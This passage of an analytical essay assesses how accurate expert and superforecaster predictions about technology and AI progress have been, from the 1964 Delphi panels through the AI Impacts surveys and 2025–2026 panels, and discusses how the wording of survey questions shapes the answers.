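*Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight* (Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues, 2019) found a similar problem when it checked a study of the medical-device industry five years later. Some technologies that the experts expected hadn't arrived, and others had arrived unexpectedly. Apreda and colleagues argue that the experts had failed to think consistently in terms of functions, meaning what a device does for its user. A forecast that people will read the day's news at home, for example, can come true even if the facsimile printers expected to deliver it never catch on.

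The organisers reported in the fourth questionnaire that most of the automation panel thought a universal language was feasible but would never be developed, because automation would reduce the need for it. The panel had anticipated the effect of translation software, which lets people keep their own languages. Gordon and Helmer nevertheless included a universal language in their portrait of 2000, so the mistake arose when they turned the panel's answers into a story.

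Another category error was to put everything on one scale. The science panel's chart begins with cheap desalination and ends with telepathy, and control of gravity appears between them with a median in the 2060s. Engineers in 1964 knew how to desalinate water, so a date for making it cheap was an estimate of how long the work would take, but nobody knew whether gravity could be controlled, and there was no progress to extrapolate. Gordon and Helmer were surprised that the panel hadn't rejected the idea outright. A median combines the panellists' doubts about whether something is possible with their guesses about how long it would take. Asking about these separately would have been clearer.

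### What the panels left out

All four final charts omit satellite navigation, mobile phones, email and video games. Success rates don't reflect these omissions, because scorers can only check forecasts that the panels made. Gordon and Helmer accepted that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and that it had to concentrate on what people could extrapolate from the present.

The panels had imagined some of the developments missing from their final charts. The science panel's second questionnaire lists the miniaturisation of electronics down to the molecular level, which is close to the trend that made personal computers possible. The automation panel's second questionnaire lists a permanent phone number for each person and, apparently, a pocket-sized high-speed computer. The organisers may have removed some of the best ideas when they pared down the lists, because few people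 shared them.

Other omissions are harder to prevent. Odlyzko points out that people often use a technology in ways its inventors never intended, and an expert on the device has no special knowledge of those uses. The National Research Council warns that a whole community can fail to recognise a disruptive technology, and recommends groups whose members vary in age, education, specialism and culture.

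### Which of these errors should we expect about AI?

The problem of assuming continued funding partly applies to AI forecasts. AI research lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again around 1990, after disappointing its sponsors. Today many companies fund it and earn money from customers, so its future doesn't depend on a single government budget, as Apollo's did. But the largest systems need enormous investment, and laws or public opposition could also slow them. Forecasters who assume, without saying so, that the investment will continue and nothing else will interfere are repeating the weapons panel's mistake.

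The comparison with AI is weaker for difficulty. Fusion researchers could wait decades for their next large machine, whereas AI researchers can run many experiments in a week. The IQ-test forecast shows that experts can badly underestimate the difficulty of an AI problem, but it was made when nobody had a method that worked. In more recent surveys, experts have often made the opposite error and predicted AI milestones later than they came. Confusing ability with use remains a serious risk, because a program that can do a job in a test may take years to replace the people who do it.

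Forecasters' interests matter at least as much as they did in 1964, but it is harder to say which way they bias forecasts. The head of an AI company can attract investors by predicting early success, while a professor who has publicly doubted the technology can protect a reputation by predicting a late date. The results of Ecken and colleagues suggest that people will give a feared catastrophe too low a probability, but someone whose job is to prevent it may have reasons to stress the danger. People who already expect AI to be powerful are also more likely to work on it, which could produce the link Tichy found between expertise and optimism without any wishful thinking. Knowing that a forecaster has an interest is therefore not enough to correct the forecast.

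AI forecasters are less likely to overlook exponential growth than the panellists of 1964 were, because they have decades of data on computing power and often build their forecasts on it. They may instead extend a trend after its causes have changed, or assume that more computing power will solve a problem that needs a new idea. Category errors remain almost unchanged in AI surveys. Asking when machines will match people assumes that this will happen at one recognisable moment, but AI systems already far surpass people at some tasks while failing at others that people find easy.

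## How accurate have expert surveys about AI been so far?

Nobody can yet score a forecast that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, but two polls from the early 1970s are old enough to check. Experts in later surveys also gave dates for many smaller achievements, and some of those dates have passed.

### Two polls from the early 1970s

In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) shows their answers in a graph. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the graph's values as 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to 62, so they are almost certainly counts of people, not percentages. The median answer was therefore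 50 years, or 2022.

The 18 people who chose 20 years or less were clearly wrong. The 19 who chose 50 years were probably wrong too, since the best chatbots of 2022 could hold a conversation but couldn't do most of an adult's work. It is harder to say whether any machine qualifies as of December 2026, because AI systems can now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades but still struggle with housework. If a machine that clearly qualifies arrives in the late 2020s, the median forecast will have been less than ten years too early, over a wait of more than fifty years.

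The poll's results look cautious compared with what some leading researchers hoped for. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites a later account in which John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. But Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, found only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in a collection of forecasts about human-level AI, most of them public statements. The early researchers' reputation for wild optimism is therefore based on far fewer people than answered this poll. Grace also warns that the poll offered few options, so someone who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

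In the second poll, 41 AI specialists estimated dates for a list of hypothetical products. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues ran it as a three-round Delphi and reported it in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973). They also described the results for engineers in a 1974 IEEE Spectrum article, which gives expected dates for working prototypes of nine products.

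| Product | Prototype expected | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | Police forces were searching fingerprint files by computer by about 1980 | About right |
| Order taker that understands speech | About 1980 | Bell Labs demonstrated a spoken airline reservation system in 1980 | About right |
| Factory robot that can see | About 1980 | General Motors used a camera-guided robot to pick up castings around 1980 | About right |
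| Automatic diagnostician | About 1980 | Programs of the 1970s worked from data that doctors entered, and broad diagnosis from patients' own answers came in the 2020s | About right / late |
| Player of any board or card game | By 1980 | DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules in 2017 | Late |
| Robot tutor near a teacher's level | Early 1980s | A program taught one programming language well in the mid-1980s, but open conversation came in the 2020s | Late |
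| System that monitors incoming information and draws its own conclusions | Early 1980s | Research assistants built on language models do this in the 2020s | Late |
| Typewriter that takes normal speech | Mid-1980s | Microsoft matched professional transcribers on recorded phone calls in 2016 | Late |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s | Surgeons implanted a permanent artificial heart in 1982, but no artificial liver can replace a real one | About right / not yet |

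Between three and five of the nine products arrived by the dates the specialists gave. If the specialists meant that each product had a 50% chance of arriving by its date, they did well, since a calibrated panel would get 4.5 right on average. But the article gives no probabilities for the dates, and a specialist who felt sure of them would have been badly overconfident. A separate workshop of engineers did worse. They agreed that all nine products were likely to be available within fifteen years, but by 1989 nobody had even a prototype of the typewriter, the general game player or the system that draws its own conclusions.

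The products that arrived on time could work with a small vocabulary or a fixed set of objects. Three of the four late ones had to handle anything a person might say or write, as did automatic translation, which the 1964 panel also forecast wrongly.

### The surveys since 2012

Later organisers asked for a probability with each date and defined the main event more carefully. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, use a stricter threshold called **high-level machine intelligence**, which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They ask separately when machines could take over every occupation.

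AI Impacts sent its surveys to people who had published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, from 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers those from 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of a similar group, with similar questions.

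| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% year for the main event | 50% year for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2060 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Doing every task and doing every occupation are nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap between the 2023 answers reflects the wording of the questions more than the prospects for AI. None of these dates has passed. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent did give a 10% chance of success by 2022, but events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so the lack of success by then isn't evidence against the panel.

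Changes between surveys provide some indirect evidence of accuracy. People who expect to learn something that will make them move their date earlier should move it now. Large revisions should therefore be hard to predict, and a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that forecasters keep underreacting to news. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only one year earlier. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019, their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for this to mean much. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release. One large revision isn't a run, but it does suggest that AI researchers hadn't anticipated ChatGPT much better than anyone else had.

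### Twenty milestones due by 2026

The 2016 survey allows a much better test because its respondents also predicted when AI would reach 32 smaller milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. For 20 of them, the median predicted date was within ten years of the survey, and all of those dates have now passed.

A milestone counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. A public demonstration therefore shows that a milestone is feasible, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it isn't, because perhaps nobody tried. The table sorts the 20 milestones by whether anyone had demonstrated each one by its median forecast year.

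| Median year | Done by then | Depends on the reading | Not shown by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | Poker at World Series level | StarCraft from a video of the screen; learning to sort long lists | New levels of Angry Birds; folding laundry |
| 2023–2024 | Transcribing speech; translating text; writing simple Python code | Answering factual questions from the web; grouping unfamiliar objects; telephone banking | Beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice; assembling any LEGO set |
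| 2025–2026 | Beating professional testers at all Atari games; reading aloud like a voice actor; writing a good school history essay; answering open-ended questions; answering questions with no settled answer | Recognising an object seen only once | Learning to translate speech from subtitled films |

Of the 20 milestones, 9 arrived by their median year on the strict count and 15 on the generous count. A calibrated panel would average 10, with a standard deviation of 2.2 if the milestones are independent and 3.8 if they have the weak correlation of 0.1 used earlier. The researchers were almost perfectly calibrated on the strict count. On the generous count they expected milestones a little too late, but luck could explain the difference.

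Some of the successes came years early. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, and in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set of Atari games. StarCraft is harder to judge. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019, but it got its information from the game's software, while the milestone requires a program to play from video of the screen.

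The failures mostly involve using hands or learning quickly. The respondents expected a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. Robots could fold a basket of laundry by 2024, but much more slowly than a person. A program celebrated in 2021 for learning Atari games quickly still needed two hours of play for each game, not the 20 minutes specified in the survey.

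### The mathematics came decades early

The respondents put the other 12 milestones after 2026, and two of those dates were far too late. They expected an AI system to match the best entrants in the Putnam Competition, a very hard mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, around 2050. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best student scored 90. The respondents also expected AI to be routinely proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by about 2060. AI systems produced many such proofs in 2026. A strict judge might not count this milestone as met yet, because it also requires the system to come up with the theorems and people still chose most of the problems, but it is very unlikely to take another thirty years.

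In 2023 AI Impacts added a milestone to its survey for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Respondents expected AI to do this around the middle of the century, about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". This was three years after the survey, when respondents had expected it to take at least 25. They also seem to have got the order wrong, because nobody has reported an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list.

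Even AI enthusiasts expected some milestones too late. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, whose participants were committed to building human-level machines. Their median dates were 2030 for passing a nine-year-old's school exams, 2040 for passing a Turing test (in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone), and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Chatbots could pass the school exams by 2023. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges who chatted with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the program for the human 73% of the time.

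These early arrivals are less independent than they look, because exams, proofs and conversation all benefited from the same advance, training very large language models and then teaching them to reason at length. Someone who failed to foresee that advance would have been wrong about all three. The results are therefore strong evidence that researchers missed one very important development, but weaker evidence that they are generally too cautious.

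Respondents to the 2023 survey gave 33 of its 39 tasks at least even odds of being feasible by 2033. They expected that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents could do both by 2026. But the survey's method makes some dates later than the respondents may have intended. Grace and colleagues kept every old task in the questionnaire, whether or not they thought someone had already achieved it. They asked how many years remained and fitted each person's answers with a curve that starts at the date of the survey, so the combined date always lay in the future, even if AI could already do the task. ChatGPT, for example, could already write simple Python code when the 2023 questionnaires went out. This may partly explain why 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016 had later dates in the new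 surveys.

### Forecasts of test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare AI models. It gives forecasters a number to predict and a clear rule for deciding the outcome, so organisers have used benchmarks heavily since 2021.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%. On the last day of the forecast period, Google announced a model that scored 50.3%. The forecasters also underestimated progress on a broad exam called MMLU, predicting 57% when the result was about 68%. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition programs can withstand deliberate attempts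 to fool them, predicting 70% when the result was 67%. They were skilled forecasters rather than AI researchers, so the contest is weak evidence about the accuracy of AI experts.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were **superforecasters**, people selected for their record of accurate short-range forecasts. They answered questions about long-term dangers and many shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public.

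Both groups also underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. General caution about technology therefore can't explain the AI errors, because it would have led participants to underestimate both.

One of the worst misses was again in mathematics. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. On this question alone the Brier scores are

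$$(0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.95 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0.086 - 1)^2 \approx 0.84$$

where saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The specialists thought the event almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, and the Brier score gives them little credit for it, because both groups were so far from the truth. "About equally accurate" can therefore hide differences that would matter to someone preparing for an unlikely event.

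### The panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and compares their answers with the public's. In the fourth wave, in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model's score on a benchmark of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast.

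This result is less dramatic than it sounds. The test had only 15 problems, according to a comment under the article, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by about three. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total.

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered a better-known measure, the **time horizon** estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI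 Timelines* (2026), on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. METR had measured the same pace at a 50% success rate for the years up to early 2025, so many panellists may have continued the older trend. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If 80% horizons have grown that fast since May, a model would have passed 3.4 hours before the end of May and eight hours by October. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. This is an extrapolation, and METR's 50% horizons can't be used to check it because they are much longer than the 80% horizons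 that the panel was forecasting.

The same experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take much longer. The organisers defined it as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90% of the tasks better than a professional in the top tenth, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

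The 2050 date isn't a 50% year, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. For an overall probability of 50%, the conditional probability $q$ has to satisfy

$$0.80 \times q = 0.50, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 62.5\%$$

which lies halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065. The experts' overall 50% year was therefore about 2057. This is approximate, since it combines medians of different answers, but it is later than the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence in the 2023 survey. That is odd, because AGI on this definition excludes physical work and so should be easier. The two groups and their questions differ too much to conclude that experts have become more cautious. They also differ too much to support the common claim that every expert survey now gives earlier dates than the last.

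### Adoption and economic effects

Those forecasts are about what AI systems can do. Experts may err in the opposite direction when they forecast whether people will use the systems and what will happen to jobs as a result. We can't tell from the AI Impacts surveys, because the organisers told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The forecasts about occupations come closest, because they require machines to be cheaper than people as well as better. *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) lists the 2016 dates as 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail workers and 2053 for surgeons. The date for truck drivers is nearly here and looks too early. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver on a Texas motorway in 2025, but no company can yet replace drivers on all roads and in all weather. In 2022 and 2023, respondents moved all three dates later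 but moved the date for AI researchers earlier. This fits the results for the smaller milestones, where the forecasts were too early for physical work and too late for mathematics.

Telephone work shows how far the use of AI can lag behind its capability. The 2016 respondents expected AI to provide telephone banking as well as human operators by about 2024, and voice systems were arguably good enough by then. Yet Revelio Labs found in "After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking" (October 2026) that global call centre employment was only 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Anyone who read the capability forecast as a forecast about jobs would have greatly overestimated the job losses.

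The best-known error of this kind was one person's prediction, not a survey result. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also do a lot of other work.

Panels have only recently begun to forecast economic effects, and nobody has scored those forecasts. In the expert panel's fourth wave, the median expert expected people with at most one year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies until 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The experts expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. They also gave even odds that by the end of 2032 three companies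 with five or fewer employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. Some of these questions have a first deadline at the end of 2026, but most can't be scored for years.

The idea that experts underestimate capabilities and overestimate adoption is plausible but poorly tested. It fits the few cases above and the 1964 panel's forecast that automation would displace a quarter of the work force. But people may remember Hinton's remark because it turned out to be wrong. The panellists now expect larger effects from AI. In 2025 and again in 2026, they rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

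### Are expert forecasts about AI too slow?

There is strong evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress on test scores. Their predictions were too low in 2021, 2022 and 2025, and probably in 2026. The forecasters included AI researchers, specialists in other fields and superforecasters.

Critics reply that benchmarks are a selected sample. Benchmark designers choose problems that current models fail but later ones might solve, and developers then work to raise their models' scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mainly by language models under human direction, reports that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Progress on benchmarks is therefore faster than progress on work that is hard to grade, such as managing a team or caring for a patient.

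This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of AI's general ability, but it doesn't excuse the forecasting errors. The panellists knew which benchmark they were forecasting and could have looked up how quickly AI systems had beaten earlier ones. Selection would explain the errors only if organisers publicised the surprising results and ignored the rest. That may be a problem with the examples in the expert panel's announcements, but it is much less of a problem for the 2022 tournament, whose score covers all 38 near-term questions that had resolved.

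The 2016 milestones are the fairest test of the critics' view, because the organisers chose them years before the outcomes and included robots, games and writing as well as mathematics. The researchers were close to calibrated on the 20 that were due by 2026. Their forecast dates were far too late for the hardest mathematics and too early for laundry and LEGO. Computers can check mathematical proofs unusually easily, which helps developers train models on them, so the critics are probably right that the milestones reached furthest ahead of forecast are not typical.

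By contrast, *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series on the forum LessWrong, checked individuals' public forecasts about 2025 from the preceding three years and found that most overestimated progress. The collection is a convenience sample, and people who publish a specific forecast for the next year tend to be those who expect something striking. As in 1972, the most vocal forecasters seem to have been more optimistic than the typical researcher.

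Moving every date in these surveys earlier would therefore correct some forecasts and make others less accurate. The date for high-level machine intelligence is especially hard to adjust, because it requires machines to be better than people at every task and so depends on the last task they master. Solving mathematics 25 years early doesn't bring that date any closer if robots still can't wire a house. It could do so indirectly, if AI systems that are good at mathematics and programming speed up research on everything else. AI Impacts asked about a stronger version of this idea, that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

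## How should the questions be worded?

The automation panel's item about an IQ-test machine began as a question about when computing machines would become "the most significant intelligence on earth". When Gordon and Helmer asked this in the second questionnaire, at least a quarter of the members gave "never" as their 50% year. In the next round the organisers asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last round they added that "comprehend" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median then moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

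More than the wording had changed, although Gordon and Helmer thought these figures "speak for themselves". As with the heredity item, the panel's membership had changed and members had seen one another's views. The panel had also first given probabilities for a series of time intervals, and later gave the years by which members felt 50% and 90% sure the event would have happened. Surveys of AI researchers suggest that this change in the form of the answer can alter the forecast dates by itself.

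Adding the IQ test replaced the original question and left it unanswered, because a machine could score 150 without being the most significant intelligence on Earth. Defining "comprehend", however, was a clarification, because it settled in advance whether a machine that gives the right answers has to understand them.

The science panel's item on personality drugs moved even further.

| Round | What the panel was dating | Median | Quartiles |
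|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Popular use of personality-control drugs | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
| 3 | Widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs of this kind | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
| 4 | The same, but excluding alcohol and specifying changes in personality | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

The median fell by 67 years while the lower quartile fell by only four. Some members had apparently pictured something close to existing tranquillisers from the start, and others something much stranger. The new wordings were also stricter, ruling out narcotics and alcohol and requiring social acceptance. The stricter version of an event can't happen before the looser one, so the earlier dates must have come from the feedback, the new form, the changes in membership or a clearer picture of the event, and nobody can now separate these effects. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they could not "point to a general pattern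 of success" in bringing panels closer to agreement by rewording questions.

### Every task or every occupation

A **framing effect** is a change in answers caused by asking the same question differently. The AI Impacts surveys show a very large one, which is easier to interpret than the 1964 changes because the organisers randomly assigned respondents to different wordings.

In the 2023 survey, one group forecast high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and another forecast the "full automation of labor", which covers every occupation. The combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave full automation of labor a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

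These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task they can also do every occupation. If $T_{\text{occ}}$ and $T_{\text{task}}$ are the years in which the two become feasible, then

$$T_{\text{occ}} \le T_{\text{task}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(T_{\text{occ}} \le t) \ge P(T_{\text{task}} \le t)$$

for every year $t$. The 50% year for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, and the survey put it 69 years later.

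The objection that a job is more than a list of tasks works only if respondents took "task" to mean something small and self-contained, as many may have done. Otherwise, deciding what to do next in an operation and coping when something goes wrong are also among a surgeon's tasks. The questionnaires also differed in other ways. The organisers told only the group forecasting tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They asked the other group about several particular occupations first, which may have brought obstacles to mind.

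Some respondents may also have been thinking of machines actually taking over the jobs, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe the forecast for full automation as requiring "economic deployment".

The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, so 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations can't both be good estimates. The survey can't show which group was further off, and anyone who quotes only the 2047 date has in effect sided with the group asked about tasks. Earlier surveys also had a gap, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. The 13-year shift in the date for tasks between 2022 and 2023 may still be informative, because the wording stayed the same. But when two surveys use different definitions, a difference between their dates may come entirely from the definitions.

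### Years, percentages and odds

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Some respondents named the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50. The second group tended to expect AI later. Sarma and colleagues report that framing a question differently, while keeping the same definition, can shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years.

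A likely reason is that someone who has to name a 50% year must accept that the chance will reach 50% at some point, while someone asked for the chance within ten years can answer "zero". Neither form of the question is neutral, so AI Impacts combines answers from both. A survey that used only one would probably have produced a different headline date.

The form of a question matters most for very small probabilities. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100. When the institute asked for odds of "1 in X" and supplied examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered the answers as much as the change from percentages to odds did, since they gave respondents very small numbers to start from. Either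 way, few people can have had a settled probability in mind before they were asked.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Careful wording can be wasted if the organisers misreport the question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three waves of an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. One question offered slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. The institute announced that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

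The institute asked the panellists what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their answers therefore didn't give the probability of any scenario. An expert who was 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" and one who was 99% sure would both have answered 30%.

To see how far a vote share can be from a probability, let $P$ be the chance that the rapid scenario gets the most votes. Let $s_1$ be its average share of the vote if it wins and $s_0$ its average share if it doesn't. The expected share is then

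$$0.23 = P s_1 + (1-P)\,s_0$$

The published figure of 23% is compatible with different values of $P$. If the panel will be unanimous whatever happens, $s_1 = 1$ and $s_0 = 0$, so $P$ is 23%. If an expert is certain that "moderate" will win but expects 23% of colleagues to disagree, $P$ is zero. If the expert thinks "rapid" will either win narrowly with 40% of the votes or get none, $P$ is about 58%.

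Critics pointed this out in November 2025, and by early December the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement. The corrected finding is that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. A co-author defended asking about votes because they make it possible to reward accurate forecasts about something with no obvious measure. That is a fair defence of using the panel as a judge, but the organisers could have kept the vote and asked for the probability that "rapid" would win it. The institute later did this for AGI, asking for the probability that most panellists will agree that it exists.

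Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. One critic thought the slow scenario was already close to AGI. The report's reply was that some panellists thought the world had already reached it. When people disagree this much about whether a description fits the present, their forecasts of when it will fit are hard to compare.

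### Writing questions that someone can score

A **resolution criterion** is a rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether a forecast came true. Nobody wrote one for "reliable weather forecasts" in 1964, so that item can't be scored. A criterion also needs a judge. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI has since published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before considering an award. A judge would record 2026 if going by the proof, but 2028 at the earliest if going by the prize. That delay hardly matters for a 2040 deadline, but it would decide a question with a 2027 deadline.

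Before sending out the questionnaire, organisers can test a criterion by having the judges apply it to today's AI. If the judges can't agree whether today's AI meets it, they are unlikely to agree in 2030. This test would have exposed the disagreement over the slow scenario and caught milestones in the AI Impacts surveys that AI had already reached.

Respondents should give separate dates for when a technology becomes feasible, when it is first sold and when it is in wide use. The 1964 panels often had to give one date for all three. For implanted artificial organs, the organisers summarised the majority view as being that heart valves and pacemakers were already in use and whole organs would come later, but the chart shows a single bar. For AI, Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. Separate dates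 let a scorer see whether a panel misjudged the technology or the demand for it.

A single date also doesn't show whether a respondent doubts that the event will happen at all. The science panel's second questionnaire grouped all years after 2013 into one interval, so a member who expected personality drugs in 2020 and one who expected them in 2200 would both have put their probability in that interval. The 2050 median for that item can therefore only have been a rough estimate by the organisers. It is better to ask for the chance that the event will have happened by each of several years, and separately for the chance that it never will. Researchers can also calculate a Brier score for those answers at every date, which they can't do with a single 50% year.

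By the time anyone could check most of the 1964 dates, the panellists had retired or died. Modern organisers can test forecasters sooner by pairing each distant question with one that will resolve within a few years. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would undermine forecasts of slow progress: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second still needs a definition of "substantially" and a way to measure it. Good short-range forecasts don't guarantee good long-range ones, but a group that gets the near-term signs badly wrong gives readers reason to doubt its distant dates.

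Finally, organisers should test their wording by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups at the same time. The 1964 panels, with about 14 replies per round, were too small to split, but a survey with more than 2,000 respondents is large enough. Organisers can also ask a few people both versions in random order and invite them to explain any contradiction. Their explanations might show whether people who give later dates for occupations than for tasks mean it or have misread one of the questions. If the survey will be repeated, one group should get the old wording each time, so that the answers can still be compared with earlier ones.

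### Asking what would happen if

An expert who says there is a 40% chance of some AI system by 2035 may be thinking mostly about the technology, or mostly about whether investors and governments will allow it. A conditional forecast separates the two by giving the chance of one event assuming another happens.

The 1964 weapons panel gave two conditional forecasts for each system, one date for the "status quo" and one for a "crash program". It also gave a final, unconditional date that allowed for how likely a crash programme was. The final dates were less precise than the status-quo dates by a median of 30%, which means that the quartile range typically became about 1.4 times as wide. Gordon and Helmer attributed the wider range to uncertainty about whether governments would start a crash programme. The panellists agreed more about engineering than about politics, and a single date would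 have hidden this.

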